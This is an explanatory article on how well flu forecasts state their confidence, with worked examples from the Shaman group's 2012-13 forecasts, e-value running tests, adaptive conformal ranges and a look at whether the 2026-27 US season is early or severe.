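Dividing a season into phases can be difficult. Delphi's rule starts and ends the peak phase at half the season's maximum, so when Oregon had two peaks of the same height in 2024-25, the whole stretch between them counted as peak. The rule also requires the season's maximum, which nobody knows until later. Sorting forecasts by recent growth is better if the results are meant to guide people during the season.

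It helps to look at the individual errors in each phase as well as the average. Delphi's simplest model, which continued the trend of the past four weeks, was mostly accurate after the rise but sometimes "catastrophically wrong". For most models, the standard deviation of the scores exceeded their mean, so a few very bad forecasts could dominate the average.

Good coverage in every group would still not prove that the model describes flu correctly. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a method can have correct coverage even when none of the models it considers is true. This matters little while seasons stay alike, but in a worse season an incorrect model may no longer have good coverage.

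### Feeding the system an outbreak larger than any on record

If history has no season severe enough, a forecaster can simulate one:

1. Create an outbreak 1.5 or 2 times as large as the record, with a known peak.
2. Turn the infections into weekly reports, adding the usual noise, delays and revisions.
3. Give the forecasting system one week of reports at a time, as in a real season.
4. Look up the confidence of each forecast in the ordinary table and compare it with how often the forecasts are right.

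The forecaster should run this check with more infections and, separately, with more reporting per infection. The reporting check doesn't need a simulator, because the forecaster can simply double every figure in an old season. This makes the outbreak look twice as large but leaves the peak in the same week, so a system that handles the change well should still predict that week, or at least make a less confident forecast.

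The Seattle forecasts of 11 January 2013 effectively show what happens when the reports double, because raising the scaling factor from 2.5 to 5 has the same effect on the model. The higher factor moved the predicted peak farther from the true one, yet the confidence rose from 50-60% to 80-99%. Before the season began, Shaman's group could have run the same experiment on any of its seven past winters.

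Large outbreaks are easier to measure, so confidence can reasonably rise during one if the hit rate rises with it. A gap between the two is the warning sign. Testing on simulated outbreaks is too easy if the simulator uses the same equations as the forecasts, because the model's assumptions are then true. A simulator with several strains, age groups or changing reporting provides a harder test, but it still includes only the problems its designer thought of, and few people would have thought to simulate search data that became more inflated every week.

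### Repeating the hindcasts under other assumptions

A forecaster who isn't sure of the scaling factor can repeat the hindcasts with several plausible values. If the predicted peak moves by more than the week allowed either side while the stated confidence stays high, that confidence doesn't account for uncertainty about the factor. The check can miss this problem if the range of values is too narrow. In the hindcasts behind the Chicago forecast, factors of 4 to 10 worked best, so a forecaster who tried only those would have missed the 2.5 that did better in 2012-13.

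The best check is to vary whatever the forecaster knows least about. On 4 January 2013, Shaman and colleagues published a second set of forecasts from a version of the model that ignored humidity. Its predicted peaks were within a week of the main version's in all twelve cities. For Chicago, it predicted a peak in week 49 or 50, with 55-99% confidence, and both versions were wrong. Both versions used the same observations, so their agreement was no evidence that the model's assumptions about those observations were right. By contrast, raising the scaling factor from 1 to 5 moved Seattle's predicted peak from week 5 to week 1 or 2.

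Forecasters can also repeat the hindcasts using the data as first published instead of the final figures. When Delphi gave one of its 2024-25 flu models the corrected figures, the average score improved by about 20% and coverage improved too. The gain came while flu was rising and around the peak, with almost none during the decline. Hindcasts on corrected data will therefore overstate a model's accuracy most in the weeks when hospitals most need the forecasts. If the hit rate drops sharply with first-published data, the percentages from corrected data are too high for real-time use. This check needs an archive of old releases, and revisions may be larger in a bad winter than in any winter the archive covers.

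### Comparing the current season with the hindcasts

Once the season has started, the forecaster can compare it with the hindcasts by current level, growth rate, and the parameter values needed to fit the model to the data.

The current level and growth rate should be compared with past values from the same time of year, as well as with all past values. Eighteen thousand hospital admissions in a week may be ordinary at the end of December but unprecedented in October. The comparison should also cover the two measures together, because a level and a growth rate can each have occurred before but never in the same week.

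The fitted values can reveal a problem that the raw data don't. If most runs need contagiousness close to the highest the model allows, or nearly the whole population susceptible, the model can barely produce enough flu to match the outbreak. A running total of estimated infections can also reveal the mismatch. With a factor of 2.5, no city passed 70,000 infections per 100,000 people in any hindcast season. If a city passes that total while flu is still rising, its outbreak is outside the range of those seasons, regardless of the percentage the table gives for its forecast.

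A forecaster who checks many measures will often find one outside its past range. With seven past seasons, a new season has a 1 in 8 chance of setting a new high on any one measure, assuming the seasons are exchangeable. With five unrelated measures, the chance of at least one new high is 49%. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers this figure, but one mild excess still shouldn't cause alarm. Staying in range doesn't make a season safe either, because the number of reports can be ordinary even when the share of sick people they represent has changed.

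### Peaks called too early, with growing confidence

A forecast that flu has already peaked can be proven wrong long before the season ends. If the predicted peak was week 49 and week 51 turns out higher, the forecast has missed by at least two weeks. Confirming a correct forecast takes longer because flu might rise again.

On 21 December 2012, the group predicted peaks in week 49 or 50 for Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Houston. By 4 January, the highest week so far was 51 in Atlanta and 52 in Chicago, so two of the four forecasts had already failed. The lowest confidence stated for each city implied about 1.25 misses among the four by the end of the season. Two misses were not much evidence on their own, but the number could only rise, and it reached four when Dallas and Houston peaked in week 3.

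Another sign of a mismatch is a predicted peak that keeps moving in the same direction. Between 30 November and 4 January, the predicted peak moved later in ten of the twelve cities, stayed the same in St. Louis and moved earlier only in New York. If a forecaster can expect next week's forecast to put the peak later, this week's forecast should already do so. Strictly, this applies to the average of a forecast distribution, but the group used the most common week. The twelve cities also shared one winter, so they aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence.

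Over the same five weeks, the upper confidence figure rose in ten of the twelve cities. In Atlanta, the lowest figure never fell below 80%, although flu there kept rising after the predicted peak week. A forecaster could catch this by printing the number of forecasts that have failed for the city that season beside each new percentage. Confidence normally rises as data accumulate, so a rise is suspicious only when the same data keep contradicting earlier forecasts.

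### A running test

Each season has only one peak, so there is no quick way to test the probability given for a peak forecast. But most flu forecasters now also publish ranges for the next week, which can be checked every week. If observed values fall outside those ranges too often, that suggests the model is poorly suited to the current season, although good results one week ahead don't prove that its peak forecasts are reliable.

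Suppose a forecaster publishes a 90% range each week for the following week. The test works like this:

1. Start with a value of 1.
2. If the outcome misses the range, multiply the value by 4.
3. If it lands inside, multiply by 2/3.

The result can be thought of as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets every week that the range will miss, at odds that are fair if the forecaster's claim is true. A 90% range should miss one time in ten, so the expected multiplier is:

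$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1$$

On average, the gambler neither gains nor loses. If the ranges miss too often, the money tends to grow. Three misses and one hit give:

| Week | Result | Multiplier | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Miss | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | Hit | 2/3 | 10.7 |
| 4 | Miss | 4 | 42.7 |

The order makes no difference to the final value of about 43. After m misses and k hits, the value is 4^m × (2/3)^k.

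A value of 20 or more is strong evidence against the claim, because a true 90% claim has at most a 5% chance of ever producing one. Suppose the claim is true in 1,000 seasons, and the test stops in each season as soon as the value reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so the final values should average 1 and add up to about 1,000. Each season that reaches 20 adds at least 20 to that total, and no other season can reduce it because the values are never negative. So on average, at most 50 of the 1,000 seasons can reach 20. The general result is Ville's inequality, which states that the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

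This test is useful during an outbreak because a forecaster can check the result every week without raising the chance of a false alarm above its set limit. With an ordinary significance test, the forecaster has to decide in advance when to look, and looking every week raises that chance. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) use tests of this family, based on multipliers called e-values, to monitor inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models mostly passed. A more elaborate group of models was overconfident and failed mostly during upheavals such as the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed such episodes.

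The test works even if outcomes in different weeks are related. It requires only that each range have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, given what people knew when they placed the bet. The forecaster must also decide beforehand which version of the data to use, since a later revision can move the outcome outside the range.

### What the running test misses

The multipliers 4 and 2/3 are suited to detecting ranges that miss 40% of the time instead of the claimed 10%. Each is the suspected rate divided by the claimed rate, which gives 0.4/0.1 for a miss and 0.6/0.9 for a hit. If the true miss rate is 40%, the value will typically pass 20 after about ten weeks. If the true rate is 20%, the value tends to shrink, even though the ranges miss twice as often as they should.

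Betting on a miss rate of 20% gives multipliers of 2 and 8/9, which detect mild overconfidence better. But at the typical rate of growth, the value would take about 67 weeks to reach 20, more than two flu seasons. Within one season, the test can detect only serious failures, and a low value doesn't show that the 90% claim is right.

Quiet weeks also slow the test. Eight hits in a row before flu takes off reduce the value to 0.04, and it then takes five straight misses to pass 20, instead of three from a fresh start. *Bet on Features* (2026) shows that the test remains valid if the bets depend on things known beforehand. A forecaster could therefore decide in October to bet only in weeks when admissions have just grown by more than 10%, and leave the value unchanged in the others. Restarting the test after seeing a few misses would be cheating, because the forecaster would be choosing the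 starting point to suit the result.

Hospitals care most about outcomes above the range, which should happen 5% of the time. A test for these could multiply by 6 when the outcome lands above the range and by 14/19 otherwise. The expected multiplier is again 1 (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 14/19), and two outcomes above the range in a row give a product of 36.

A test can also use the exact PIT value. Arnold and colleagues show that any probability density on the scale from 0 to 1 gives valid multipliers. The simplest multiplier is twice the PIT value, which averages 1 if the PIT values are evenly spread. Outcomes with PIT values of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.92 would all fall inside a 90% range, but together they raise this test's value to about 6.2, an early hint that the forecasts are too low.

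If many people run the test, some will get false alarms. Even if all 39 models in the CDC's evaluation of 2025-26 were calibrated, up to two on average would pass 20 at some point.

### Forecasts that overlap, and states that miss together

Multiplying is not safe for forecasts made three weeks ahead, because one surprise can make three of them miss before the first outcome is known. In the extreme case, three successive 90% ranges always hit or miss together. If the forecasts are calibrated, all three miss 10% of the time, which raises the value to 64, and all three hit the other 90% of the time, which lowers it to 0.30. The average is then about 6.7 instead of 1, and the test raises a false alarm one time in ten after only three forecasts.

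Running three separate tests, each using every third week, solves this. Within each test, the forecaster knows the last outcome before placing the next bet. The average of the three test values is 4 if all three forecasts miss and 2/3 if all three hit, so its expected value is 1 again.

The three tests produce their results in different weeks, so their average no longer has the guarantee against ever reaching 20. Grob and colleagues describe a correction that averages the highest value each test has reached so far and divides by e × log(h), where h is the number of weeks ahead and e is about 2.718. For three weeks ahead, the divisor is about 3, so the average of the highest values must reach about 60 instead of 20. It is also valid to stop at any time, wait two more weeks and then compare the ordinary average with 20. Publication delays can make even one-week-ahead forecasts overlap, and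 they then need the same treatment.

Correlated places cause a similar problem. If 50 states always missed together, multiplying their e-values would give 4^50 after one bad week. Arnold and colleagues point out that an average of e-values is still an e-value, even if they are correlated. The forecaster should therefore average the states' multipliers within each week and multiply only across weeks. If 40% of states miss their 90% ranges, that week's multiplier is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 2. After five such weeks in a row, the product would be 32, which is above 20.

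This test would have raised an alarm quickly in autumn 2022. For 95% ranges, the equivalent multipliers are 8 for a miss and 12/19 for a hit. In its worst week, the CDC's combined one-week-ahead forecast missed 71% of outcomes, giving an average multiplier of about 5.9. Two weeks like that would multiply the test's value by about 34. However, because of the averaging, a single state whose forecasts fail all winter would hardly affect the national figure, so it needs a separate test.

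### Is the 2026-27 season early or severe?

The flu season started early in the United States in 2026. In late October, ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026) reported that the hospitalization rate was low but higher than at the same point in any season since the 2009-10 pandemic. Data from the pharmacy chain Walgreens suggested that flu was about four weeks ahead of recent seasons.

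As of the CDC's 4 December update, 30 states had high or very high levels of flu-like illness, nearly twice as many as a week before, according to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026). The CDC estimated at least 85,000 hospitalizations by then. Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a dashboard of CDC hospital data, shows 17,955 admissions in the week ending 28 November.

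The table compares this season with recent ones for the range check. The mid-November figures come from *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* (Gibbs, 2026). The late-2025 figures and the early-December hospitalization rates come from two Becker's Hospital Review articles, *3 states with high virus levels* and *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years*.

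| Measure | 2026-27 | Earlier seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, last week of November | 17,955 | 4,960 in 2025 |
| Growth in admissions | 24% a week over two weeks | 52% in the last week of November 2025; about 44% a week in autumn 2022 |
| Share of tests positive | 11.8% in mid-November | 2% a year earlier; 14.7% around Thanksgiving 2022 |
| Hospitalizations per 100,000 so far | 12 by mid-November | By early December: 36.1 in 2022, 9.5 in 2023, 6.9 in 2025 |
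| Highest week of admissions | 17,955 so far | Season peaks from under 25,000 to over 50,000 |

So far, this season looks early rather than severe. By mid-November, it had caused more hospitalizations per person than any season since 2010-11, except 2022-23, had caused by early December. But its growth is slower than in two recent autumns, and its highest week is well below recent peaks.

The official rating is consistent with this but not yet conclusive. The CDC rates each of its three measures as low if the highest week so far is below roughly the 50th percentile for past seasons, moderate up to the 90th, high up to the 98th and very high above that. The middle of the three ratings becomes the rating for the season. Because the method uses the highest week so far, the rating can rise as the season goes on but can fall only if the CDC revises the data. A "low" rating in early December therefore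 describes only the season so far. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) cautions that an early start doesn't necessarily lead to a higher peak or a more severe season.

Shifting the calendar is one way to tell an early season from a more severe one. If this season is simply four weeks early, the end of November corresponds to the end of December in other years, which is when admissions peaked in both 2023 (just under 25,000) and 2025 (over 40,000). A season like those, moved forward by four weeks, would be peaking about now, so continued growth through mid-December would suggest that this season is not just early. At 24% growth a week, admissions would reach about 27,500 in the week ending 12 December and pass 50,000 around New Year. These figures are a benchmark, not a prediction, because growth usually slows before a peak. This season could also peak late, as one did in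 February 2025, and the four-week estimate from pharmacy data is rough.

The CDC's forecasters expected between 10,900 and 41,400 admissions in the week ending 12 December. Admissions would pass the top of that range only if they grew by about 52% a week for the two weeks after 28 November, as fast as they grew in the last week of November 2025. The peak of 2024-25 was higher than 41,400, so the forecast is still within the range the forecasters have on record.

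A better reason for caution is that little of that record resembles this season. Only 2022-23 had this much flu this early, and the combined forecast's coverage was worst that season. Changes in the virus may add to the uncertainty. Nearly all the viruses that laboratories have subtyped are H1N1, and the CDC has just designated a new subclade for those that have been accumulating genetic changes. In the CDC's laboratory tests, most of the recent H1N1 viruses are similar to the one in the vaccine, but the changes could still leave more people susceptible than in past winters. If so, forecasters who use transmission models might first notice it in the fitted values, because fitting this season's data would require more susceptible people or greater contagiousness than in any hindcast.

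## What should forecasters do with the percentages once a season has left the record?

When a season is more severe than any in the record, forecasters can repair the model, train it on more data, widen the prediction ranges when results fall outside them, lower the stated confidence, or stop giving percentages. Their options depend partly on what they are forecasting. If they predict hospital admissions each week, they can use the errors to adjust later forecasts that season, but a forecast of the peak week has only one result, which comes too late to use.

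### Estimating the scaling factor

Shaman's group set its scaling factor before the 2012-13 season and halved it in January. In a report that month, the group wrote that it wanted to eventually have rules for setting the factor in each outbreak, for instance from the strain's virulence. A forecaster could also estimate the factor from the data. Each run would start with its own value, drawn from a wide range such as 1 to 20, and the weekly correction would adjust it along with the number of susceptible people.

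Early in a season, the data contain very little information about the factor. Suppose ILI+ doubles every week, from 100 to 200 to 400. A factor of 5 gives 500, 1,000 and 2,000 infections, and a factor of 2.5 gives 250, 500 and 1,000. Both series double every week, so the model can fit either. The data can distinguish them only once the outbreak has left few enough susceptible people to slow its growth, and by then the peak is close. Until then, the runs should predict different peaks, and the stated confidence should be low. Outside evidence, such as the Australian survey of how many sick people had a flu test, can narrow the factor's range earlier.

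The forecasts of 11 January 2013 suggest that each city may need its own factor. A factor of 2.5 gave correct forecasts for six of the eleven cities with a known peak. A factor of 1 was also correct for six, including Chicago, Dallas and Houston, where 2.5 had failed. Choosing the better factor for each city would have given nine correct forecasts, but nobody could have made that choice in January. With two tries per city, some of the successes are also probably luck.

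The forecaster then has to rerun the hindcasts in the same way, estimating the factor afresh for each past winter. The new percentages would include errors from misjudging the factor, which a table built with one fixed factor leaves out. This is the best remedy for the fault of 2012-13, but it takes a lot of computing and still leaves only seven winters, most of them mild.

Error ranges for estimated quantities should also contain the true value as often as stated. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) estimates how many people each case infects, using simulated flu data for which the true answer is known. The standard formula's 95% range contained the true value only 51% of the time. Across six confidence levels, its coverage differed from the stated level by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 4 for ranges from conformal prediction.

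### Borrowing from longer records and other places

At the start of the 2023-24 season, the national data on flu admissions contained only one typical flu season. In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) added two measures with longer histories, ILI+ and hospitalization rates from a smaller network of hospitals. They put all three on a common scale by taking fourth roots and adjusting for the usual level in each place. Then they trained decision trees on data from every measure and place together to predict how much flu would change over the next few weeks.

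Flusion had the best (lowest) average score in the CDC's challenge that season, and its 95% ranges contained 96.7% of outcomes. Ray and colleagues retrained its main component on less data to find out why it did well.

| Training data | Average score | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three measures, all places together | 30.3 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
| Three measures, each state separately | 37.8 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
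| National admissions data only, all places together | 41.5 | 36.1% | 83.8% |

The extra measures raised coverage of the 95% ranges by about 11 percentage points. This is strong evidence that older data on a related measure can help when the main record is short. The measures didn't have to be fully consistent over time, since the score improved slightly, to 29.1, when Ray and colleagues left out their corrections for changes in testing and reporting.

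However, the test covers only one season, a moderate one. The training data also left out the 2009 pandemic and the two quiet seasons during COVID-19. Because Flusion predicts the change from the latest week, its forecasts can exceed every past level, but its decision trees can't predict changes much larger than those they learned from. Ray and colleagues also tried a version that ignored the current level of flu, partly because using that level might make forecasts worse in an unusually high or low season. This version scored 12% worse than the main one in 2023-24, but a severe season would have been a fairer test of the idea.

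Using a longer record can also mean giving up newer data. In 2024-25, one Delphi model used the same two older measures and another used emergency department visits. The visit data covered only recent years, so the second model could not use the older measures. Its population-adjusted score was about 10% better than that of the forecasts Delphi submitted, so current information may be more useful than a long history in a severe season.

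### Training on simulated outbreaks

A simulator can produce outbreaks larger than any on record. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, trained a forecasting model on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data. The simulations included diseases spread between people, by mosquitoes or through the environment, as well as reporting delays and missed cases. *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated data, reports that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis.

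In seven tests on real diseases, Mantis's 95% ranges contained 87-92% of outcomes. For local flu hospitalizations they contained 92%, compared with 78-79% for three standard methods. That is good for a model not trained on real flu data, but the ranges were slightly too narrow, and these averages don't show what happened in the largest outbreaks. In one example, Mantis accurately predicted the height of a dengue epidemic's peak in the Brazilian state of Alagoas but predicted it 18 weeks too early.

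Lemaitre and Lessler got a less favourable result from simulated data alone. Their image-based flu model did best when 30% of its training examples were real and 70% simulated. It scored 9% worse when trained only on real seasons and 12% worse when trained only on simulated ones, even though there were many more simulated seasons. Mantis may have done better because its simulations were far more numerous and varied.

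Lemaitre and Lessler also tried scaling the intensity of their training seasons up and down, but this generally made the forecasts worse. A severe season may also have a different shape, with a later peak or several peaks, so enlarging an ordinary season isn't enough to prepare a model for it.

In hindcasts, the improved model's 90% ranges contained 85% of outcomes in both 2023-24 and the severe 2024-25 season. But those hindcasts used corrected data, and the ranges from the version that Lemaitre and Lessler submitted in real time in 2024-25 contained only 52.6%. Ranking past errors limits how much confidence forecasters can claim, and adding simulated winters doesn't raise that limit because they can't be assumed to be exchangeable with real ones.

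### Widening the ranges after each miss

Conformal prediction normally requires exchangeability, but Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a version that doesn't. After each outcome, the forecaster changes the miss rate used to set the next range:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate allowed this week. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The step size η controls how much each result changes the allowed rate. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005.

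| Week | Allowed miss rate | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Wide enough for 90% of past errors | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | Wide enough for 94.5% of past errors | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | Wide enough for 99% of past errors | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unbounded | Hit |

The allowed miss rate is below zero in week 4. No set of past errors can support such a rate, so the range has no limits, which makes it certain to contain the outcome but useless to readers. The allowed rate then rises by only 0.005 a week, so the range stays unbounded for seven weeks, about a quarter of a flu season.

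Gibbs and Candès prove that the miss rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data behave. If $\alpha_1$ is the allowed rate at the start, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most:

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}$$

For a 30-week season in this example, that is 63 percentage points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Working through the rule week by week gives a tighter bound of at most five misses, or at least 83% coverage. But in that worst case, the ranges for the other 25 weeks are unbounded, so the forecaster could truthfully report 83% coverage even though every finite range had missed.

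A smaller step avoids these extremes but reacts too slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 on daily stock market data, and the method kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed ranges did not. With that step, a single miss would hardly change a flu range, and it would take 23 straight misses to make the range unbounded. Stock markets provide about 250 outcomes a year, but a flu season provides only about 30. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also stresses that the guarantee is weaker than the usual one, because it applies only to average coverage over the whole series.

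Forecasters have started to use related methods for epidemics. *TREA-Net* (2026) forecasts dengue with 90% ranges based on past errors, which it updates as outcomes arrive. Large new errors widen the ranges without making them unbounded. In four example regions in Malaysia and Mexico, the ranges contained nearly all outcomes up to eight weeks ahead, though a few examples can't establish coverage in a record season. *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), partly motivated by the CDC's epidemic forecasting, trains a neural network to adjust the ranges using patterns in the data, so that they can widen before an outcome falls outside them.

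For weekly admissions, I would expect a moderate step and a cap on the range to work best, but the cap removes the guarantee.

The method can't correct the confidence of a peak forecast like Chicago's. It is also slow to correct forecasts made three weeks ahead, because forecasters will have published several more ranges before they learn of the first miss.

### Allowing for the chance of a severe season

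A forecaster can also leave the ranges alone and lower the percentage. Take the earlier record in which 90% ranges contained 94% of outcomes in nine ordinary winters and 54% in a severe one. The 90% average is right only if one winter in ten is severe. If the forecaster thinks this winter has a 40% chance of being severe, the honest figure is:

$$0.6 \times 94\% + 0.4 \times 54\% = 78\%$$

To keep the 90% label, the forecaster would have to widen the ranges by about 57%, assuming normal errors centred on zero. Coverage would then be 99.7% in an ordinary winter and 75% in a severe one. Because the 90% would be correct on average but too high for a severe winter, it is better to publish the coverage for each kind of winter as well as the average.

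The 54% coverage comes from a single winter and could easily be wrong. If coverage in the next severe winter were 30%, the accurate figure would be 68% instead of 78%. The forecaster also needs an estimate of how likely a severe winter is that doesn't come from the same short record.

### How well can anyone judge that chance?

The CDC publishes an outlook each August based on past trends, expert opinion and models of possible scenarios. For 2024-25, it gave a nearly 80% chance that the combined peak in hospitalizations for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) would be similar to or lower than the year before, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations* (2024). The combined peak was similar, at 19.3 per 100,000 people compared with 21. But according to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*,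 the experts had also expected a similar or lower flu peak, and flu had its first high-severity season since 2017-18. The combined forecast was still correct because COVID-19 and RSV had lower peaks.

For 2025-26, the CDC expected a combined peak within 20% of the previous season's, with "low to moderate confidence", as quoted in SDAHO's *CDC releases respiratory illness season outlook* (2025), a notice from South Dakota's hospital association. It expected a moderate flu season because it had not recorded two high-severity seasons in a row in more than 20 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC projects moderate flu season*. That is weak evidence, because four high-severity seasons placed at random among 21 would have about an even chance of never being consecutive.

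The outlook did fairly well anyway. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports a moderate flu season and a combined peak of 16.6 per 100,000, 15% below the previous season's. The COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous season's, although the CDC had expected it to be similar or higher.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked five of its most accurate forecasters to judge the same season. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025), dated 24 November, they gave a 28% chance of high severity and a 3.5% chance of very high severity. They had raised the first figure from 21% because of mutations in the H3N2 virus, but gave more weight to past seasons and to immunity left over from the previous winter than to the mutations. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026), the combined chance of high or very high severity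 was 44% by 8 January, because cases were rising as they had in earlier severe seasons.

This table shows how each estimate would change the stated coverage if a high rating meant a winter like the severe one in the example.

| Source | Chance of a severe season | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-winter example | 10% | 90% |
| CDC ratings since 2003-04 (4 of 21 seasons) | 19% | 86% |
| Metaculus, 24 November | 31.5% | 81% |
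| Metaculus, 8 January | 44% | 76% |

The moderate season doesn't show that 44% was too high. The forecasts of the peak are easier to judge. In November, the Metaculus forecasters expected flu hospitalizations to peak at 9.7 per 100,000, and in January they raised that to 10.7. The actual peak was 13.3, in a week that ended 12 days before the January update.

That was the second-highest weekly peak since 2010-11, according to a CDC report copied in FluTrackers' *US FluView weekly surveillance flu report 2025 2026 season for trend analysis*. Yet the CDC rated the season moderate, and *Influenza Activity in the United States* (Budd, 2026) describes its peak activity and severity as within historic norms overall. Because the rating combines several measures, someone forecasting hospital admissions should estimate the chance of record admissions rather than of a high rating.

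Betting markets haven't provided better estimates so far. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) studied 16 markets on US flu hospitalizations from January to May 2026. The markets scored better than only about 17% of the models in the CDC's challenge. On two of three scores, the best combination of the markets and the CDC's forecast gave the markets no weight. In the earliest market, traders gave almost 8% probability to a fall in the cumulative hospitalization rate, which is impossible. These markets covered the next weekly figures and attracted little money, so they don't directly test whether traders could judge a season's severity in autumn.

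Experts may be more useful for judging the causes of severity. Hoyt and colleagues asked public health experts about flu in Pennsylvania, with only five minutes per question. The experts did slightly worse than a simple model at predicting the size of the peak, but they gave 25% probability to the actual share of H3 viruses, which often cause more severe illness, while the model gave it 6%.

### Labelling or withholding the percentage

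In January 2013, Shaman and colleagues warned readers to treat their borrowed percentages as speculative and preliminary. The warning was honest and easy to add, and it required no new hindcasts. But readers can't tell from such a warning whether 80% should be 70% or 30%. The same report still listed 90-99% for Chicago's old forecast, although its text named Chicago among the cities where the forecasts seemed to be wrong.

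Withholding the percentage prevents that kind of misreading, and it is the better choice when the forecast has already failed or the model can barely produce enough flu to match the data. But planners must then make their own guess, and nobody can later check the forecaster's calibration. Stating confidence in words has the same drawbacks, because "low to moderate confidence" doesn't correspond to any hit rate.

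### Are wide ranges any use to a hospital?

Most of these remedies produce wider ranges or lower percentages, and hospital managers may complain, sometimes fairly, that they can't plan beds with either. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, the 50% ranges for flu hospitalizations contained 62.7% of outcomes and the 95% ranges contained 99.6%. If the errors were normally distributed, the 50% ranges were about a third wider than necessary, and the 95% ranges were about half again as wide as necessary. A hospital that always staffed for the top of the range would pay to staff many empty beds.

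But a manager doesn't necessarily need a narrow range. Suppose a hospital will need 100 beds in an ordinary winter and 160 in a severe one. Each unused bed costs 1 unit, and each missing bed costs 9. If the chance of a severe winter is p, the expected costs are:

- 540p with 100 beds, because 60 beds are missing in a severe winter.
- 60(1 − p) with 160 beds, because 60 beds are unused in an ordinary one.

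Planning for the larger number is cheaper whenever p is above 10%. Every estimate in the table above is at least that high, so the manager can decide without knowing which estimate is right. A forecaster who gave a narrow range around 100 beds would have made planning look easier and led the hospital to the wrong decision.

The estimates matter more when the two costs are closer. If a missing bed costs only 1.5 times as much as an unused one, the extra beds are worthwhile only when p is above 40%. They would then be justified under the January estimate but not under the November estimate from Metaculus. A vague forecast is a problem for this hospital, but false precision wouldn't help.

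Timing also limits which remedy a hospital can use. According to Dudley and colleagues, expanding hospital capacity or buying ventilators often takes six to eight weeks. Hospitals can use ranges that widen after a miss to plan next week's staffing, but those ranges come too late for decisions about capacity or ventilators, which must be based on the chance of a severe season.

For such decisions, two conditional forecasts may be more useful than one wide range. The CDC did this for COVID-19 in August 2024. One scenario had a peak of 7.2-9.7 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, and the other had a peak of 4.2-5.8. The peak in the national hospital data was 5.5, within the lower range. A hospital could have prepared for the lower range and decided in advance what would make it switch to the higher one. A year later, the CDC's scenarios overestimated the COVID-19 peak, although they predicted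 its timing to within about a week. Conditional forecasts can all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption.
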